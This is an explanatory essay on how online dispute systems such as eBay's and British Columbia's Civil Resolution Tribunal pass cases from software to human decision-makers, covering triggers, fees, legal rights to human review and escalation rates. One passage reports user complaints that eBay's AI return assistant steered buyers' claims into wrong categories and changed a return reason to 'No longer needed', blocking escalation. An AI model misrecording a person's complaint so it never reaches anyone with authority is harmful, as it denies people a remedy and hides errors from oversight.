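# Designing escalation from automated agents to human decision-makers

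## What escalation is and how a dispute reaches a human

Escalation means passing an undecided or contested case from an automated process to a person with authority to decide it. For example, a customer-service program escalates a refund claim when it transfers the claim to an employee who can grant or deny the refund. Online dispute resolution (ODR), the settling of disputes through software, has worked this way for more than twenty years, mainly because of the volume of disputes. It usually proceeds in stages, from diagnosis and negotiation to a decision. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, reports that eBay had more than 60 million disputes a year and estimates that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have handled them all. Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system, and his colleagues therefore wrote software to handle ordinary cases and brought in people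 only for exceptions.

Human mediators handled the early online disputes. In 1999 eBay asked a University of Massachusetts centre to try mediating online between its buyers and sellers. Katsh, who co-founded the centre, writes in *ODR* that the pilot took in 200 disputes in two weeks; NCTDR's *History*, the centre's own page under its later name, says "over 150". eBay then gave the work to SquareTrade, a start-up that added a web-based negotiation stage before mediation. SquareTrade had handled over 300,000 disputes by the time of UNCTAD's *E-Commerce and Development Report 2003* (2003), a survey by the UN's trade and development body. In 2003 eBay began to build its own system. Courts and tribunals in Singapore, the Netherlands and Canada followed, and later some in the United States, according to Rule in Pew's *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*. The European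 Union opened a platform for consumer disputes in 2016, but it stopped operating in 2025, partly because few people used it, according to UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), an expert paper for the UN's trade-law commission.

### One dispute, four stages

Suppose Ruth pays $80 on a marketplace for a second-hand coffee grinder listed as fully working. When it arrives, the motor cuts out after a few seconds. She wants her money back, but Karel, the seller, thinks she broke it. The price is ordinary for such a dispute. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) gives an average purchase price of about $75 where nothing arrived and $100 where the item did not match its description.

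UNCITRAL's *Notes techniques sur le règlement des litiges en ligne* (2017), the French edition of a non-binding guide to online dispute resolution (ODR), would call Ruth the claimant and Karel the respondent. The guide reserves the word "neutral" for a natural person who helps the parties resolve the dispute. It calls the software the platform, and whoever runs the software the administrator. "Operator" is a handier word for the administrator, meaning the company, court or agency that runs the system and sets its thresholds. Thresholds are the values (a number of days, a sum of money) at which a case moves on to a human. ODR always requires an operator, unlike mediation in person. Some operators are also involved with the parties outside the dispute. eBay, for example, sets sellers' fees and suspends accounts, and Rule concedes that users rarely saw it as impartial.

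Ruth begins with diagnosis by filling in a form. She picks "not as described" over "not received", then "defective", then the remedy she wants, a full refund. On eBay, the software composed the buyer's opening message from choices like these and gave the buyer no open text box. Rule's team had noticed that a hostile first message usually soured the whole exchange, and that the buyer was usually the angry party. Sellers, who already had the money and feared a bad rating, did get a text box. Good information at this point can also prevent a dispute. A buyer who starts to worry on day four may relax on learning that parcels from that seller's area take seven days on average.

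The next stage is structured negotiation. Karel writes that the grinder worked when he packed it and offers $20. Ruth holds out for $80. The software supplies the forms, keeps the record and counts the days, but Karel and Ruth do the bargaining. UNCITRAL's *Online dispute resolution for cross-border electronic commerce transactions* (2012) contained draft rules, never adopted, that would have given Karel seven days to respond, and the pair ten days from his response to settle, before the case moved on automatically.

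If the two still can't agree, a human mediator may join them. This step is called facilitation, and the mediator helps the parties agree but cannot impose an outcome. SquareTrade's *Working with eBay* page listed filing and negotiating as free and a mediator as $20 per eBay case, which would be a quarter of the amount Ruth and Karel are disputing. SquareTrade told users that the mediator would not weigh their evidence or rule on who was right, and would recommend a resolution only with both sides' consent. Ruth and Karel's mediator talks him up to $40 and her down to $60, but they get no closer than that.

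The dispute ends in adjudication. A member of the marketplace's staff reviews the listing, the messages and Ruth's video of the stalling motor, and orders a full refund, provided she returns the grinder. The decision binds Karel in practice even if he disagrees, because the marketplace can reverse the payment itself. It does not settle every possible claim between them. If the motor had caught fire and scorched Ruth's kitchen, a scheme like eBay's would still have limited her to the purchase price and original shipping, and she would have had to go to court for the rest.

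### What counts as escalation

The case escalates only when it reaches the staff member. The mediator, also a human, was already reading every message but had no authority over the $80. By this test, SquareTrade's service for eBay had plenty of human involvement but no escalation. Rule's team, which replaced that service, decided against a system that only helped the parties reach agreement because it would have left many of the hardest cases unresolved. A seller in Karel's position already has the money, so he can stonewall if the process stops at mediation.

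Governments in UNCITRAL's working group agreed on negotiation followed by facilitated settlement, but could not agree on whether the final stage should bind the parties, since countries differ on whether a consumer can sign away the right to go to court before a dispute exists. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, the group considered one track ending in binding arbitration and another ending in a non-binding recommendation. The published guide leaves the nature of the final stage open. On the recommendation track, a human can give an opinion on the case, but this falls short of escalation unless something makes the parties follow it.

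Under one option in the 2012 draft, the neutral who had tried for ten days to bring about a settlement would then decide the case. The case would escalate while staying with the same person, who would gain the power to decide it.

Several other events resemble escalation, and people often use the word for them.

An *appeal* comes after a decision. Suppose Karel never answers, and the software refunds Ruth when his deadline passes. This is a default decision, made because the other side did not respond. Karel then complains, and an employee reviews the file. The case is borderline because the employee is the first human to see it, but it counts as an appeal because a decision already stands and the money has moved. eBay's process for unpaid auction bids allows human review only on appeal, after a penalty.

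Operators sometimes use "escalation" more loosely. PayPal's *Additional information about your claim* tells a buyer that the dispute has "been escalated to a claim" and that PayPal will probably find for the buyer if the seller does not respond within about ten days. If a program applies that rule, nobody with authority has considered the claim, even though the notice calls it escalated.

An *approval* is a human's confirmation of an act that the software has already chosen. If an employee must click "confirm" on every refund, the marketplace has an approval step. It is still an approval step if only refunds above $50 need the click, even though the threshold singles out cases like Ruth's, as escalation might. The software has already chosen to refund Ruth $80, and the employee only confirms it. It becomes escalation when the employee takes over the decision and can order $40, or nothing,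 instead.

In a *refusal*, nobody receives the case. Ruth might see a message on her form that the scheme does not cover kitchen appliances, along with the address of customer support. The marketplace has refused her case if she then has to start again from an empty email. But if her file goes to that address and someone with power over the refund has to open it, the marketplace has escalated the case, even though the message reads like a refusal.

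Finally, a small language model may pass a difficult complaint to a larger, more expensive one. This is *routing to a stronger model*. It is not an escalation, however capable the larger model is, because no person receives the case. If the larger model also cannot resolve Ruth's complaint and sends it to the staff, only that second transfer is an escalation.

### What "automated" has meant

People in the field call both Ruth's form and the ready-made opening message automated, though neither requires the software to understand anything. UNCTAD wrote that SquareTrade's negotiation forms had "no algorithms at work that analyze responses". Later, Austin (2017), in *Online dispute resolution*, described the same service as a mixture of text-based mediation and blind bidding, in which the parties' selections and rankings could resolve a dispute automatically. UNCTAD's description is probably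 the safer guide because it is more specific and dates from when the service was running.

In blind bidding, each side enters a figure that the other never sees, and software calculates whether they have a deal. If the figures are within a set range of each other, often 30 per cent, the software splits the difference. If Ruth would take $70 and Karel would pay $56, the gap is $14, or 20 per cent of the higher figure, and they settle at $63. If Karel's figure is $40, there is no deal and neither learns how far apart they were. The secrecy is meant to encourage honest bids. The method works only when a single number is in dispute, which is why it caught on with insurance claims. It can't settle whether the grinder was broken when it left Karel's house.

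Austin describes a variant for disputes between manufacturers and suppliers that takes three bids from each side and settles the case if a claimant's bid is equal to or below a respondent's. If none is, the case goes to online arbitration. This is closer to the modern idea of an agent that escalates than most ODR systems are, because software negotiates and a human with authority takes over when it fails. SmartSettle, a more ambitious program, relied on the parties to put values on several issues at once, then suggested packages that might leave both better off.

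The remaining kind of automation decides outcomes by rule. If a deadline passes, or a buyer collects too many penalties in too short a time, the system applies the consequence without anyone reviewing the case. Some of these decisions hurt people, but they require only tracking time and counting penalties.

Much of what is called automated negotiation is just people exchanging messages through software. The 2012 UNCITRAL paper distinguishes "assisted" negotiation, in which the parties communicate through the operator's electronic tools, from "automated" negotiation, in which the software compares their hidden offers. When Ross and Silver, in *Case Studies*, looked at live services for a British advisory group, their early impression was that everything apart from blind bidding used the online medium "simply as a platform for discourse", and that the quality of outcomes depended far more on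 the human neutrals than on the technology. That has begun to change. The experts who reported to UNCITRAL in January 2026 described dedicated platforms that often include automated tools for negotiation, mediation or even arbitration, with human intervention at some stages. Resolution Systems Institute's *Online Dispute Resolution*, a guide for American courts, mentions AI that proposes terms of agreement based on the parties' stated preferences. But the large numbers come from the older designs.

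This limits what ODR can teach anyone who is building an AI agent. Its record is good evidence about people, because operators have watched buyers and sellers with their own money at stake decide, many millions of times, whether to settle, stall or ask for a ruling. It has very little evidence on whether a program can tell that a case is beyond it, because the software rarely had to form a view of the merits. Unlike eBay's forms, a language-model agent that watches Ruth's video and proposes a refund can be wrong about her grinder, and overconfident too. Evidence about those failures has to come from experiments with such agents, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

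A designer who draws on both bodies of evidence has three questions to answer. When should the software hand a case to a person? What information, time and authority does that person need to decide it properly? And what happens to the threshold when Ruth, Karel, the marketplace or the agent stands to gain from a case falling on one side of it?

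## What sends a dispute to a human in online dispute systems

A trigger is the event that sends a case to a human. Online dispute systems have mostly used triggers that software can detect without understanding the dispute, such as a party clicking a button, a party's time to answer running out, or a claim involving a kind of goods that the operator handles separately. A language-model agent might also escalate because its confidence is low, but the older systems produced no confidence estimate.

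The triggers differ most in who controls them. A party decides whether to click the button requesting a human. The operator sets the deadlines, defines the dispute categories and fixes any limit on the amount. Legislatures can override the operator by giving people a right to human review, although most such rights apply only if a party asks for review.

### Asking eBay to step in

Rule describes eBay's design as a staircase from diagnosis to negotiation to a decision by eBay and its payment company, PayPal. Either party could move the case up a step without the other's consent. If escalation had required both parties to agree, the stonewalling sellers who had put his team off pure facilitation could still have blocked a decision. Under eBay's design, Karel can refuse to bargain but can't prevent a decision, so Ruth can weigh his $20 offer against what she expects eBay to award her.

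Rule was describing a system he began to build in 2003, but eBay still escalates disputes in stages. Under its British instructions for sellers, as of September 2026, Karel has three business days to respond with a resolution. After that, either side can ask eBay to step in, generally until 21 business days after the request opened. eBay normally answers within 48 hours, and a party who disagrees has 30 calendar days to appeal with new information. Del Duca and colleagues reported the same three-day wait in 2014, though they mentioned only the buyer's right to escalate.

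Either Karel or Ruth can ask eBay to step in, but Karel has more to lose by asking, and a sensible seller will rarely do it. If eBay finds him responsible, it refunds Ruth, seeks the money from him and gives him no fee credits. The case also counts as "closed without seller resolution", which can lower his performance rating. Once eBay has stepped in on a return, he can no longer deduct anything from the refund if the grinder comes back used or damaged. eBay's Australian overview, *Manage returns, missing items and refunds for sellers*, advises sellers to ask only after exhausting every other option.

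It is unclear whether escalating a dispute on eBay brings in a person. eBay promises that "we" will review the details, which may include software. In 2015 eBay confirmed to ChannelX, a trade news site, that algorithms decided some disputes (*Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*). eBay defended this by saying that an employee would have reached the same outcome, because the software followed the same decision process. Sellers commenting under the article complained of rulings within a minute or so of escalation. Such speed is consistent with automated decisions, but the sellers were angry and nobody had checked their accounts.

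If eBay still works this way, asking it to step in escalates some disputes but only moves others to a different program, and the parties can't tell which happened. eBay's defence has some merit because, as ChannelX said, an employee who must follow a fixed script adds little. An employee could help by departing from the script when a case doesn't fit it, but eBay's statement that the outcomes would be identical suggests that its employees had little discretion to do so.

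A human can also have wide discretion but no authority over the case. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6195491*, a British decision from 2026, concerns a seller, Miss C, who lost both her item and the money after a buyer's claim. She said eBay first told her she could appeal, but not online, and then told her she couldn't appeal at all. The ombudsman accepted her account of the bad advice. But he had power only over eBay's regulated payments company, and the unregulated marketplace had decided the claim. Although an independent human had read Miss C's whole file, her dispute with the buyer had still not been escalated.

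### A price on going further

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that opened in 2016, handles most claims in four stages, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. A claimant first answers simple questions in a free online tool, which provides legal information and template letters. If she files a claim, she and the respondent can use a private negotiation platform. A case manager then tries to help them agree, and can turn an agreement into an enforceable order. The dispute escalates only if they still disagree. A tribunal member then decides it, and the courts can enforce the decision.

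The tribunal charges according to the services people use. Except in vehicle accident claims, it usually refunds the application and response fees if the parties agree during negotiation or facilitation, which puts a price on escalating to a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a claimant has paid a $100 application fee and sees a 60 per cent chance of winning $1,000. A decision is worth $600 to her on average. Settling would also return her $100 fee, so she is better off accepting any offer above $500. If a losing respondent would have to repay her fee, she would lose it only if she lost the case, a 40 per cent chance, so the offer would have to exceed $560.

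Respondents feel less of this pressure. The response fee is $25, but the tribunal takes $25 off for filing online, so a respondent who answers online pays nothing and has no refund to lose. Because over 99 per cent of participants use the online services, the fee gives claimants a reason to settle but leaves most respondents without one. This is an odd result when the respondent is the one refusing to negotiate, though he may still want to avoid an enforceable order. Delay also burdens claimants, since the average dispute took 277 days to resolve in 2024/2025.

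A fee discourages people who have little money or little at stake, and neither has much to do with whether the case needs a human. The tribunal waives fees for people on low incomes, usually without asking for extra documents. The problem of low stakes is harder to fix. Rule's team considered filing fees and concluded that it was difficult to persuade anyone to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute. eBay itself paid for the system and weighed the cost against the customer-service calls it avoided and the trade it kept.

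eBay charged a filing fee where the stakes were higher. In 2005, its car sellers complained that buyers were demanding extra concessions by threatening to leave bad reviews. A single bad review could cost a car dealer more than a thousand dollars in lost sales. eBay brought in outside evaluators who could stop an unfair rating from counting, and charged $130 per filing. The fee paid for the scheme and was high enough to make sellers choose their cases.

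### When nobody answers

If a seller ignored a buyer's complaint, UNCITRAL's draft rules would have moved the case to the next stage automatically. On eBay, the buyer has to ask for a decision. eBay closes a request after 21 business days without activity, so a buyer who keeps waiting for the seller to reply can lose her claim.

Under a new EU directive on consumer disputes, if a trader doesn't reply within 20 working days, the body handling the case may treat this as a refusal to take part and close the file. It can extend the period to 30 working days for complex disputes. The rule doesn't apply where the trader is required to take part or where the body can reach an outcome without the trader's participation. In other cases, a trader's silence can keep the dispute from reaching a decision-maker.

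A missed deadline sends a case to a human only if the operator has written that into the rules. The safest default is probably one that doesn't reward a party for staying silent. If Karel has the money, closing the file would reward him for not replying, so sending it to an employee is probably safer.

Operators can also prevent escalation by setting a deadline for claims. Morton reports in *eBay Shortens Money Back Guarantee For Coins & Bullion To 3 Days* that eBay cut the time for some claims about coins, bullion and paper money to three days from May 2026. A collector who discovers on day five that a coin is fake may therefore have no claim to escalate.

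### Appeals that nobody read

eBay's process for unpaid auction bids kept people out almost entirely. Rule's team rebuilt it after hundreds of angry sellers had complained about the old one at a company conference in 2004. A seller reported the unpaid item, and the buyer had seven days to reply that he had already paid, would pay now or did not want to pay. The seller could end the discussion at any point and give the buyer a strike. Enough strikes led to automatic suspension.

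A buyer who thought a strike unfair could appeal by explaining why on a form. Buyers did not know that software automatically granted every first appeal. Only a second appeal went to a person. In eBay's internal data for 2007 to 2010, 98 per cent of appeals concerned a first strike, so millions of cases a year led to only a few thousand manual reviews, according to Rule. If there were 3,000 reviews and they made up the other 2 per cent of appeals, buyers filed about 150,000 appeals a year. Del Duca and colleagues, including Rule, report tens of thousands of human interventions, which would imply at least half a million appeals. The two accounts may cover different years.

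The automatically granted first appeal is better described as an amnesty for anyone who asked than as human recourse, which started at the second appeal. Even a buyer who had bid as a joke would have had his strike removed. An innocent buyer got everything that a sympathetic employee could have given him, and got it sooner, but nobody read his explanation. Rule mentions sellers who raised the shipping price after an auction closed, which is a good reason not to pay. A buyer who reported this on the form would have had his strike removed, but no employee would have learned from his appeal what the seller was doing.

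The amnesty was possible because forgiving a strike took almost nothing from anyone else. But Ruth's $80 refund has to come from somebody. A marketplace that automatically granted every buyer's first claim would take the money from Karel, or pay it itself, without hearing his side.

Rule wrote in 2017 that the process was still running with only small updates. In 2021 eBay stopped asking sellers on its British site to file an unpaid-item case and let them cancel the order after five calendar days. Under eBay's *Unpaid item policy* for Australia, updated in July 2026, the seller can cancel after four days, and eBay records the cancellation against the buyer. The buyer can appeal "in some circumstances", which the policy doesn't list. eBay doesn't promise that a person will read the appeal, and it is unclear whether eBay still grants a buyer's first appeal automatically.

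### Hidden offers that do not meet

In blind bidding, the gap between the two hidden figures determines whether a dispute goes to a human. Suppose the grinder did catch fire and scorch Ruth's kitchen. Karel's insurer accepts that it must pay, but disputes the cost of repairs. The operator allows three rounds and sets a settlement band of 30 per cent. In each round, Ruth enters a demand, *D*, and the insurer enters an offer, *O*. If the gap (*D* − *O*) is no more than 30 per cent of *D*, the case settles at the midpoint, (*D* + *O*)/2.

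| Round | Ruth's demand | Insurer's offer | Gap | Gap as a share of demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | 60% | No deal |
| 2 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 44% | No deal |
| 3 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 25% | Settles at $7,000 |

With a band of 20 per cent, the same bids would have failed in all three rounds. The band is therefore a threshold, and the operator can change it to send more or fewer cases onward even when the facts of the disputes stay the same.

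The band also affects what each side commits to when it bids. When Ruth demands $8,000, the lowest offer that produces a deal is $5,600, which would settle the case at the midpoint, $6,800. Her demand therefore commits her to accepting as little as 85 per cent of it. If she really won't take less than $8,000, she has to demand about $9,400. A wider band settles more cases but makes this adjustment larger, so a bid reflects a side's real limit only after allowing for the formula.

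The number of rounds is limited because even a failed round reveals something about the other side's bid. When her $10,000 demand fails, Ruth learns that the insurer offered less than $7,000. With unlimited rounds, she could lower her demand a little at a time until the software announced a deal, and never concede more than she had to. The insurer could raise its offer in the same way. A fixed number of rounds makes them both move in larger steps.

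What happens after the last round depends on the operator. Some operators escalate the case to online arbitration, as in Austin's three-bid variant. A plain bidding service would tell Ruth and the insurer that they had no deal, and they would go back to arguing or go to court. If a person does take over, they learn from the failed bidding only that the figures were too far apart. The two sides may really disagree about the repairs, or they may both have held out for a better deal.

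### What kind of case, and how much money

The Civil Resolution Tribunal sends one category of dispute straight towards a human decision. These are claims that someone has shared, or threatened to share, an intimate image without consent. They skip negotiation and facilitation. A case manager helps the applicant prepare her evidence from the beginning, and a tribunal member then decides. The applicant can send the order to people or companies to get the image taken down, and she pays no fee for a protection order. The tribunal gives safety and harm reduction as its reasons for the fast track. Making her bargain first with the person who posted the image would also be cruel, and would leave it online for longer.

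That category is easy to defend because it rests on what the dispute is about, and an applicant can recognise it. eBay's categories are less clear-cut. According to *Managing returns*, eBay's guidance for Australian sellers, the company automatically accepts most return requests if the seller offers returns, but not claims that an item is counterfeit, faulty or damaged. The seller has three business days to answer those. Under this rule, the human who received Ruth's claim would be Karel, the seller. That isn't yet escalation, because Karel is the other party to the dispute and can concede but can't impose a decision on Ruth.

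The outcome then depends on who chooses the category. For some buyers, eBay is replacing its return form with an AI assistant that asks questions in a chat. *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse* (Morton, 2026) collects complaints about the assistant from eBay's user forum ("INAD" stands for "item not as described"). One buyer had ordered a men's jacket and received a women's one. The buyer chose "not as described", but none of the assistant's follow-up options matched the problem, and it would not accept a typed explanation. The buyer picked the closest option, which was about fit. The seller refused the return, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour.

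Other users found that they could also lose the claim by choosing not to upload photographs. The assistant asked for photographs but offered a button, "Continue under seller's policy", for buyers who would rather not upload any. When one tester pressed it, the reason for the return changed to "No longer needed". A seller who doesn't accept returns can refuse such a request, and eBay's guarantee doesn't cover a change of mind.

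These reports and screenshots come from a handful of users, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show how a category can block escalation as well as cause it. The old form made the buyer choose from a fixed menu, but the buyer could at least see every option. If an AI agent generates the options, misclassifying the complaint could keep it from ever reaching anyone with authority.

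The amount in dispute is the easiest escalation trigger to program, but it is a poor guide to how hard a case is. In 2014 eBay had separate procedures for business equipment claims between $1,000 and $20,000 and vehicle claims between $100 and $50,000. The tribunal takes small claims only up to $5,000, but condominium disputes of any size. These limits determine which scheme a claim may enter, and none of them moves a claim from software to a human because the sum is large. Rule warns that the amount is a bad measure of how strongly people feel. A $50 dispute can also involve a harder question of fact than a $5,000 one. Still, a limit on the amount caps the cost of a wrong automated decision, which may be reason enough to set a limit.

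### Legal rights to a human

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes* (Directive (EU) 2025/2647) covers bodies that handle disputes between consumers and traders outside court. If such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must tell the parties in advance. It must also tell them of their right to request a review of the outcome by a natural person from that body. The reviewer must meet the directive's standards of expertise, independence and impartiality.

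The preamble defines decision-making as anything that influences whether the body takes the case or how the case ends, except purely administrative or technical tasks. Software that turned Ruth away because her grinder was a kitchen appliance would therefore be taking part in a decision. It is less certain that she could then demand a human, because that right applies to the "outcome" of the procedure, and a body might argue that a case it never accepted has no outcome.

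In *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution*, Kaztaridou (2025) wrote that the agreed text lets both parties have the "process" reviewed. The adopted article is narrower, since a reviewer could find that the software reasoned badly and still uphold the result. It also creates a right of appeal rather than a right to escalation. Member states do not have to apply the new rules until 32 months after the directive enters into force, which means September 2028 at the earliest, although they can act sooner. The directive also does not make a marketplace's own refund desk a dispute resolution body.

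Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires a human to be involved when certain decisions are made, and nobody should need to ask for this. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes the British version as a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An $80 refund may well be too small to qualify, but the suspension of an account that someone relies on for their living is more likely to.

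The two approaches are more similar in practice than they appear. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions where a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is contract or consent, the operator must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result, so this is also review on request. Britain loosened its version in 2025, but the ICO's *What rights do people have?* says organisations there must still let people contest an automated decision and request human intervention.

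The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires human involvement at the complaint stage. Software alone may remove a post or suspend an account, but if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The complaint triggers this requirement, so the user doesn't have to ask for a person. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions inside the platforms and that the platforms reversed about 30 per cent. If a person spent five minutes reading each complaint, the total would be nearly 14 million hours. Platforms can probably comply with much less, because "supervision" is a loose term.

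Unlike review on request, a ban on automated decisions also prevents software from granting appeals. If a rule worded like Article 20(6) had covered eBay's unpaid-item strikes, eBay could not have granted first appeals automatically, even though every such decision favoured the person appealing. The company would have had to hire people to read the appeals or make them harder to file. A legislature that mainly wants to protect the person affected could forbid only automated refusals of appeals and allow software to grant them. That would work for strikes, but not for a dispute like Ruth and Karel's, where deciding for one party means deciding against the other.

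Where no such right applies, the operator can keep secret what triggers human review. eBay's updated privacy notice took effect on 26 November 2026. *eBay Expands Automated Monitoring, AI Training Disclosures In Global Privacy Policy Update* (Morton, 2026) reports that the notice describes enforcement of eBay's rules by automated systems "and, where appropriate, human review". A suspended seller can't use this wording to demand a review, because only eBay knows what "where appropriate" means. The notice also lets eBay limit what it reveals about how its detection and enforcement systems work.

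### Should the parties hold the trigger?

The best reason to let Ruth and Karel decide when a human comes in is that they have information the software lacks. The buyer of the jacket knew at once that the assistant had misunderstood. The assistant had no way to detect this, and a program can't be relied on to report errors it hasn't detected. Letting the parties ask for a human also means the operator doesn't have to define in advance which cases are hard. Ruth can ask for a person when the conversation stops making sense to her, even if all the operator's measurements look normal. She can also ask for one to get out of a negotiation that Karel is only prolonging.

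When review depends on a request, a dispute reaches a human only if somebody asks. A buyer who never appealed an unfair strike kept it, while a less deserving buyer who filled in the form had theirs removed. People fail to ask because they don't know they can, are tired, or assume that the computer must be right. Sellers who trade every day also know the procedure far better than a one-time buyer. Rule therefore advises designers to compensate for the advantage of repeat players, which a right to request review does not do by itself.

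Operators worry more about the opposite problem, that everyone will ask for a human. Some people will ask because they are angry or because a second opinion is free, and others will ask to put pressure on the other side. Given its volume of disputes, eBay could not have survived if most buyers had gone straight to the top step, but evidently most didn't. eBay tells buyers that most cases end without its stepping in, even though they can ask it to do so after only three business days. A short wait and a real chance of settling seem to have deterred many of the requests that a fee would otherwise deter, at least for small purchases.

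On balance, each party should be able to escalate alone, after a short wait and for a fee low enough that someone with a good $80 claim would still pay it. The operator should also add triggers for people who can't reasonably be expected to ask or wait. The tribunal's treatment of intimate images is a good model. The software should also escalate the case by itself when the respondent doesn't reply, especially if he is holding the money.

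None of this helps if the request has to pass through the same software that made the mistake. The jacket buyer had a right to ask eBay for a decision and got one, but the assistant had already filed the claim under the wrong heading. A "none of these" option with a text box that an employee reads might have been enough.

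## What an escalation rate measures

An escalation rate is the share of cases entering a system that reach a human decision-maker. Operators like to quote a low rate because it seems to show that their automated stage works. They reason that either party to a dispute can easily ask for a person, so if 95 per cent of disputes end without anyone asking, the parties must have preferred what they already had to whatever a person might have given them.

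This is a decent argument when its conditions hold. Ruth is the best judge of whether $50 is enough for a faulty coffee grinder. If she could have had a ruling within two days by pressing a button, not pressing it is evidence that she was content. But the argument assumes that a dispute that never escalated was resolved, and the rate doesn't show whether it was. For example, the disputes that end without eBay stepping in include requests that eBay closed because nobody had acted on them.

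### How a dispute ends without a decision

Suppose Ruth's $80 claim never reaches the marketplace's staff. She and Karel may have settled for $50 on the platform. Or they may have settled privately, with Karel sending her the $50 and Ruth cancelling the claim, in which case the operator's records show a withdrawal. She might also have withdrawn the claim because she discovered that she had been overfilling the grinder.

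Abandonment can look the same in the records. Ruth decides that $80 isn't worth another evening of messages, and either cancels the claim or lets it expire. After a default decision, Ruth has her money, but nobody has heard from Karel, who may have been in hospital. Finally, Ruth may want a person to decide but find her escalation blocked, perhaps because an assistant has recorded her complaint about a broken motor as a change of mind.

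All of these lower the escalation rate by the same amount, but only some gave Ruth and Karel an outcome that either of them would call fair.

### One tribunal, several rates

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal publishes enough detail to break down its escalation rate. It closed 6,928 disputes between April 2024 and March 2025. The parties settled or withdrew 3,740 (54 per cent). Tribunal members made final decisions in 1,598 (23 per cent) and default or non-compliance decisions in 1,097 (16 per cent). The tribunal refused to resolve another 286, typically because they were outside its jurisdiction or belonged in a different process, and refused to accept 207 at the start.

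The obvious escalation rate is 23 per cent, but it omits default decisions, which a human member also makes. In 1,009 cases the respondent had filed no response, and in 88 someone had broken the tribunal's rules or orders. Including these cases raises the rate to 39 per cent. Refusals to resolve are summary decisions, so including them too would raise it to 43 per cent.

The 39 per cent figure is better for planning staffing, because every default takes some of a member's time. But a member deciding a default generally assumes that the respondent is liable, which takes much less work than weighing two accounts. The 23 per cent figure is closer to how often two parties who both took part still needed a ruling. A marketplace whose software issued the defaults would report 23 per cent for the same disputes, and would look far more automated than the tribunal.

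The rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. The tribunal received 8,806 applications that year, 1,878 more than it closed, and had 8,044 open disputes at the end of it. Disputes that need a decision usually stay open longer than those withdrawn early. When the backlog is growing, quick endings are therefore overrepresented among closed cases, and 23 per cent probably understates the share of that year's applicants who will eventually need a member. A cleaner method is to follow everyone who applied in one month until the last case closes.

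The rate also varies widely with the kind of dispute. "Strata" is British Columbia's term for condominiums.

| Type of claim | Disputes closed | Final decision | Final, default or non-compliance decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle injury | 980 | 7% | 7% |
| Accident responsibility | 113 | 15% | 21% |
| Small claims | 4,715 | 23% | 45% |
| Societies and cooperatives | 77 | 25% | 27% |
| Strata | 751 | 35% | 39% |
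| Accident benefits | 144 | 35% | 40% |
| Intimate images | 148 | 69% | 70% |
| All | 6,928 | 23% | 39% |

The 69 per cent for intimate images follows from the tribunal's fast track for those claims, so it isn't evidence that the software failed.

Strata disputes go to a final decision more often than small claims do, but small claims reach a member more often when default and non-compliance decisions are counted. Those decisions end 22 per cent of small claims and only 4 per cent of strata disputes. A likely reason is that a small-claims respondent can be a stranger who ignores the notice, while a strata respondent is a neighbour or a condominium's owners' association, who will have to keep dealing with the other party and so responds to the claim.

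The 7 per cent for motor vehicle injuries is harder to explain. An insurer that sees the same question hundreds of times can predict the answer and settle, which may partly explain the low rate. But ICBC, the province's public insurer, is also a party to accident benefits disputes, and 35 per cent of those go to a final decision.

The overall rate depends heavily on this mix. Without motor vehicle injury claims, it would be 26 per cent. The tribunal expects some of those claims to stop coming in, which would raise its escalation rate even if its software and staff performed exactly as before.

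### Withdrawn, or settled?

The largest group, the 3,740 disputes that the parties settled or withdrew, is also the hardest to interpret. The annual figures combine settlements and withdrawals, but a 2026 monthly report by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, probably for July, separates them. The tribunal closed 548 small claims that month. Claimants withdrew 232, and the tribunal recorded only 22 as resolved by agreement. Members made 104 final decisions and 190 default or non-compliance decisions.

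The parties settled between 4 per cent of the small claims closed that month, if none of the withdrawals followed a settlement, and 46 per cent, if all of them did. The true figure is somewhere in between, because many people withdraw once they have reached an agreement, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal notes, but others withdraw for other reasons. For example, when staff find that a claim is outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, they offer the applicant a refund for withdrawing it. Applicants who accept have been turned away, but they are presumably counted with the people who withdrew after settling.

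The tribunal may already have the information needed to narrow this range. Claimants who settle have a reason to report it because of the fee refund. Matching withdrawals to refunds, and to the reason for each refund, would identify many of the hidden settlements.

A single month is a weak basis for a trend. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025) records about 55 per cent fewer closures than usual that month because of a strike. Default and non-compliance decisions made up 35 per cent of the month's small-claims closures, against 22 per cent in 2024/25. Any rate calculated from that month would partly depend on which employees were at work.

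The longer trend is ambiguous too. Settled or withdrawn disputes rose from 33 per cent of closures in 2018/19 to 54 per cent in 2024/25. This could mean more people are reaching agreement, but it also reflects a fall in small-claims defaults from 39 to 22 per cent, which is a separate improvement. Cases have also been taking longer lately, which gives people more time to settle or give up.

### People who never file

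The Civil Resolution Tribunal's free online tool, the Solution Explorer, raises the same problem earlier in the process. People used it 35,146 times in 2024/25, and the tribunal received about a quarter as many claims. The tribunal interprets this as "suggesting many people were able to resolve their disputes independently". Some surely did, because a firm letter based on one of the tool's templates sometimes leads to a payment.

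But the tool is anonymous, so the tribunal can't check what happened to the other three-quarters. It also counts uses rather than people, and one person may try it three times before filing once. Some users will have learned that they had no case, which is useful but doesn't resolve a dispute. Others may have looked at the forms and given up.

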